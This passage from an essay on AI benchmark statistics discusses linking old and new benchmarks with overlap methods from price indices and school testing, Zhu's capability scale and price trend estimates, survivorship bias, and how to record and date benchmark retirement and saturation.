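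The same commenter suggested keeping all the tests but letting a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it. Zhu ran a related check for whether a benchmark's difficulty differs between the two groups. Zhu could check only three of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models, because the other seven came out before nearly every model in the data. All three were flagged: OTIS Mock AIME, WeirdML and METR's time horizons. A flag could mean that later models had seen the questions, that developers had trained them on similar tasks, or that the assumed score curve fits poorly.

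### Linking old tests to new ones

None of the remedies so far removes the need to connect different tests over long periods. Price statisticians routinely connect different goods, for example when shops replace one model of washing machine with another. They link the two using a period when both are on sale, as in this example from the IMF chapter.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
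| Old model | 25 | 28 | – |
| New model | – | 30 | 35 |

Comparing March's price of 35 directly with January's 25 would give an increase of 40%, but some of that reflects the better quality of the new model. The overlap method multiplies the two changes that compare like with like:

28/25 × 35/30 = 1.307

Prices rose by about 31%. The method treats the difference between 28 and 30 in February as the value of the extra quality.

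The chapter warns strongly against a shortcut that some statisticians take when the new model's February price is missing. They assume that it was also 35, so the whole jump from 28 to 35 is treated as a difference in quality and the index shows an increase of only 12%. Someone drawing an AI chart would make the same mistake by starting a new benchmark's line where the old one ended, even though a newer model had set the first score on the new benchmark. The chart would then leave out any progress between the two models.

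The timing of the switch also matters. Price collectors tend to keep an old product until it disappears, when shops may be selling it off cheaply, so the chapter recommends switching earlier. Saturation creates a similar problem for benchmarks. In the earlier worked example, one unit of capability added 15 points on the old test and 38 on the new one, so a point on the old test seemed to be worth about 2.5 points on the new. Over the next unit, the gains were 7 and 38 points, which raised the ratio to 5.3. A capability model corrects for this, but scores near the old test's ceiling still provide poor information. Compilers should therefore start running the replacement while scores on the old test are still mid-range.

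Deveci and Ataman note that models often score lower on a new benchmark meant to be harder, either because it is harder or because leaked questions had inflated scores on the old one. Linking the benchmarks through models tested on both can't separate these causes, so it treats the whole gap as a difference in difficulty.

School systems also have to link tests, because pupils in different grades take different ones. They usually put some of the same questions in both tests, whereas AI indices rely on the same models taking both. Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling*, made eight scales from the same Colorado reading tests by varying the formula for the score curve, the way of linking the tests, and the method of estimating each pupil's ability. All eight were defensible, but growth from one grade to the next differed between scales by as much as 10% to 20%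 of a standard deviation. Estimates of how much schools had helped their pupils were in nearly the same order on every scale, with an average correlation of 0.95.

The choice of linking questions can also change the result. In *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, Student, Briggs and Davis (2025) linked mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7. Pupils seemed to improve much more from grade to grade when the linking questions came from the higher grade than when they came from the lower one. The researchers also found signs that the higher-grade questions were less comparable across grades. This is a reason to publish AI trends with several sets of linking benchmarks, including an easier and a harder set.

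Gregory, who wrote the EA Forum essay on the 2024 acceleration, suggests another way to test the assumption that every benchmark's score curve has the same shape. Researchers could simulate data in which the shapes differ and see how large a false acceleration results. The shared curve would be a serious weakness if slight differences were enough to create one, but the trend would be more believable if it took distortions much larger than any in real scores.

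### A worked case: *The Price of Intelligence*

Zhu's study uses public data to place 782 models on a capability scale. The ten linking benchmarks described earlier connect the older models with the newer ones, but this careful linking still leaves uncertainty.

Zhu fitted the scale in two stages. The first used only the ten linking benchmarks and the 480 models with scores on them, with GPQA Diamond set to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The second kept the difficulties and slopes of those ten fixed while estimating those of the other 54 benchmarks and the capability of every model. This prevents a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the connection between the two eras, which can happen in a joint fit such as the ECI's. However, any flaw in a linking benchmark affects the whole scale.

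The typical standard error of a model's estimated capability was 0.135, equivalent to about three percentage points on GPQA Diamond for a model that scores near 50%. But the errors ranged from 0.033 to 3.337, and the largest make the estimates almost useless. The strongest models had the most certain estimates, because people test leading models on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected the reverse because of saturation. The median error was 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026, so the early part of the trend is less certain.

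Zhu then checked whether the links had the same difficulty for models released in different years. Nine links had enough data for this check, and six of them failed it. Contamination could explain this, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing the six links hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the estimated price trend. The table shows the yearly fall in the price of a given quality of AI from January 2025 to July 2026.

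| How Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates | All ten links | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Drew each capability at random from its plausible range (main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Moved uncertain estimates toward the average for similar models | 53% | 30% |
| Treated the estimates as exact | 59% | 32% |

The 95% interval for the main estimate runs from 10% to 59%. With that method, the difference between the two columns could be due to chance, but with the other two methods it is too large to be explained by chance. Zhu doesn't know which method is right, so the whole table describes the result better than any one number in it.

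These figures come from the November 2026 revision, which replaced the August estimate of 52% given earlier because of turnover in the price data. Zhu had taken the August 2026 prices from live web pages and every other month's prices from archived ones. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 were gone in August, and 233 of August's 242 listings were new. For the 203 models with prices in both months, the median change was zero. The index had recorded a change of source as a fall in prices, and a check Zhu had set up in advance did not detect this.

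Ignoring new products would have been no better. An index that followed only the prices of models already on sale fell by just 7% a year, because most of the improvement came from new models that cost about as much as the weaker ones they replaced.

### Recording why each benchmark left

A compiler can record the reason for each exit with almost no effort. Price collectors already use codes for missing goods. In the IMF chapter's examples, the codes show whether an item is temporarily missing, permanently missing or out of season, and whether a replacement is comparable to the old item. Zhu likewise recorded reasons for 601 gaps in the price data and left the gaps empty instead of filling them with estimates.

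The fund data show why the reason a fund left matters. The 258 funds that closed outright had trailed similar funds by an average of 0.45 percentage points a month. Another 36 were dropped by a database manager or left for unknown reasons, and they had done slightly better than similar funds. Leaving out the first group therefore biases the average much more than leaving out the second.

Success can also remove something from a list, and saturated benchmarks resemble companies that outgrow an index of small firms. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, estimates that of all the companies in one such Indian index between 2016 and 2025, 33.1% left because they had grown too large, 33.2% because they had shrunk and 16.1% because they were no longer listed. These figures are rough because Ranse had to guess past membership from trading volumes.

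A record for AI benchmarks could use codes like these, each with a different treatment.

| Reason for leaving | What to do with the line |
|---|---|
| Saturated | Keep it and mark the date |
| Scores stalled | Keep running the test |
| Faulty or leaked questions | End the line at the last sound score |
| Replaced by a new version | Start a new line, and link the two through models that took both |
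| Too expensive, source closed or reason unknown | Treat later results as missing and report a range |

The record should also include the last score, its date, and who ran the test. Some results will still be missing, and compilers will often have to guess why a developer stopped reporting a score. But readers could recalculate the trend without having to assume, for example, that every benchmark that disappeared had been solved.

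### Reporting lifetimes

A benchmark's lifetime is the time from its release to its saturation. Reporting lifetimes next to scores would show whether new benchmarks are saturating faster than old ones, which a chart of current scores can hide. The comparison is fair only if saturation is defined the same way for every benchmark.

Zhu dates a benchmark's saturation to the first month in which at least half of the most capable tenth of models score within five points of 100%. By this rule, the common-sense test HellaSwag saturated in 2023, about four years after its release. MATH Level 5 also took about four years, and OTIS Mock AIME took less than two. Three tests are too few to establish a trend, and the number that qualify depends on the margin, rising from one at two points to six at ten. MMLU, whose faulty questions lower the maximum achievable score, doesn't qualify at five points.

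When developers abandon a benchmark before it saturates, its full lifetime is unknown. Suppose ten benchmarks come out together. Four saturate after exactly two years, and developers abandon the other six after one year, while scores are still low. The average lifetime of the saturated tests is two years, but that average leaves out the six. If developers had kept using them, the share of the ten lasting more than two years could have been anywhere from 0%, if all six had saturated by then, to 60%, if none had. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method for incomplete lifetimes, gives 0% because it assumes that the abandoned tests would have fared like those that stayed in use. A compiler who suspects that developers abandon the slowest-saturating tests first should report the range from 0% to 60%.

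Benchmark lifetimes also depend on how steep the tests are, as in the three imaginary worlds described earlier. To infer the pace of progress from lifetimes, whoever compiles the dataset needs the tests' slopes measured on a common scale.

### What AI trend datasets do now

Current datasets use some of these remedies, mostly the ones that help with linking. No AI trend dataset appears to follow all the benchmarks released in a given year, score models only on older tests, or give bounds for benchmarks with no recent results.

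| Remedy | Closest current example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel | METR's task suite | METR has revised it, and it covers mainly technical work |
| Reruns | Epoch AI's own tests on 13 benchmarks | They are not a random sample of neglected benchmarks |
| Linking through overlap | The ECI and Zhu's scale | Both assume one shape of score curve |
| Exit record | Artificial Analysis's version history | It doesn't give a reason for every removal |
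| Lifetimes | Zhu's saturation dates | Only three benchmarks have one |

The ECI's uncertainty intervals cover only errors in the data that Epoch AI has. They don't allow for what models might have scored on benchmarks outside the index.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers monitor saturation, report uncertainty and set criteria for retiring or revising a test. Those steps would give people who compile trend datasets better information about benchmarks in current use, but someone would still have to run the neglected ones.
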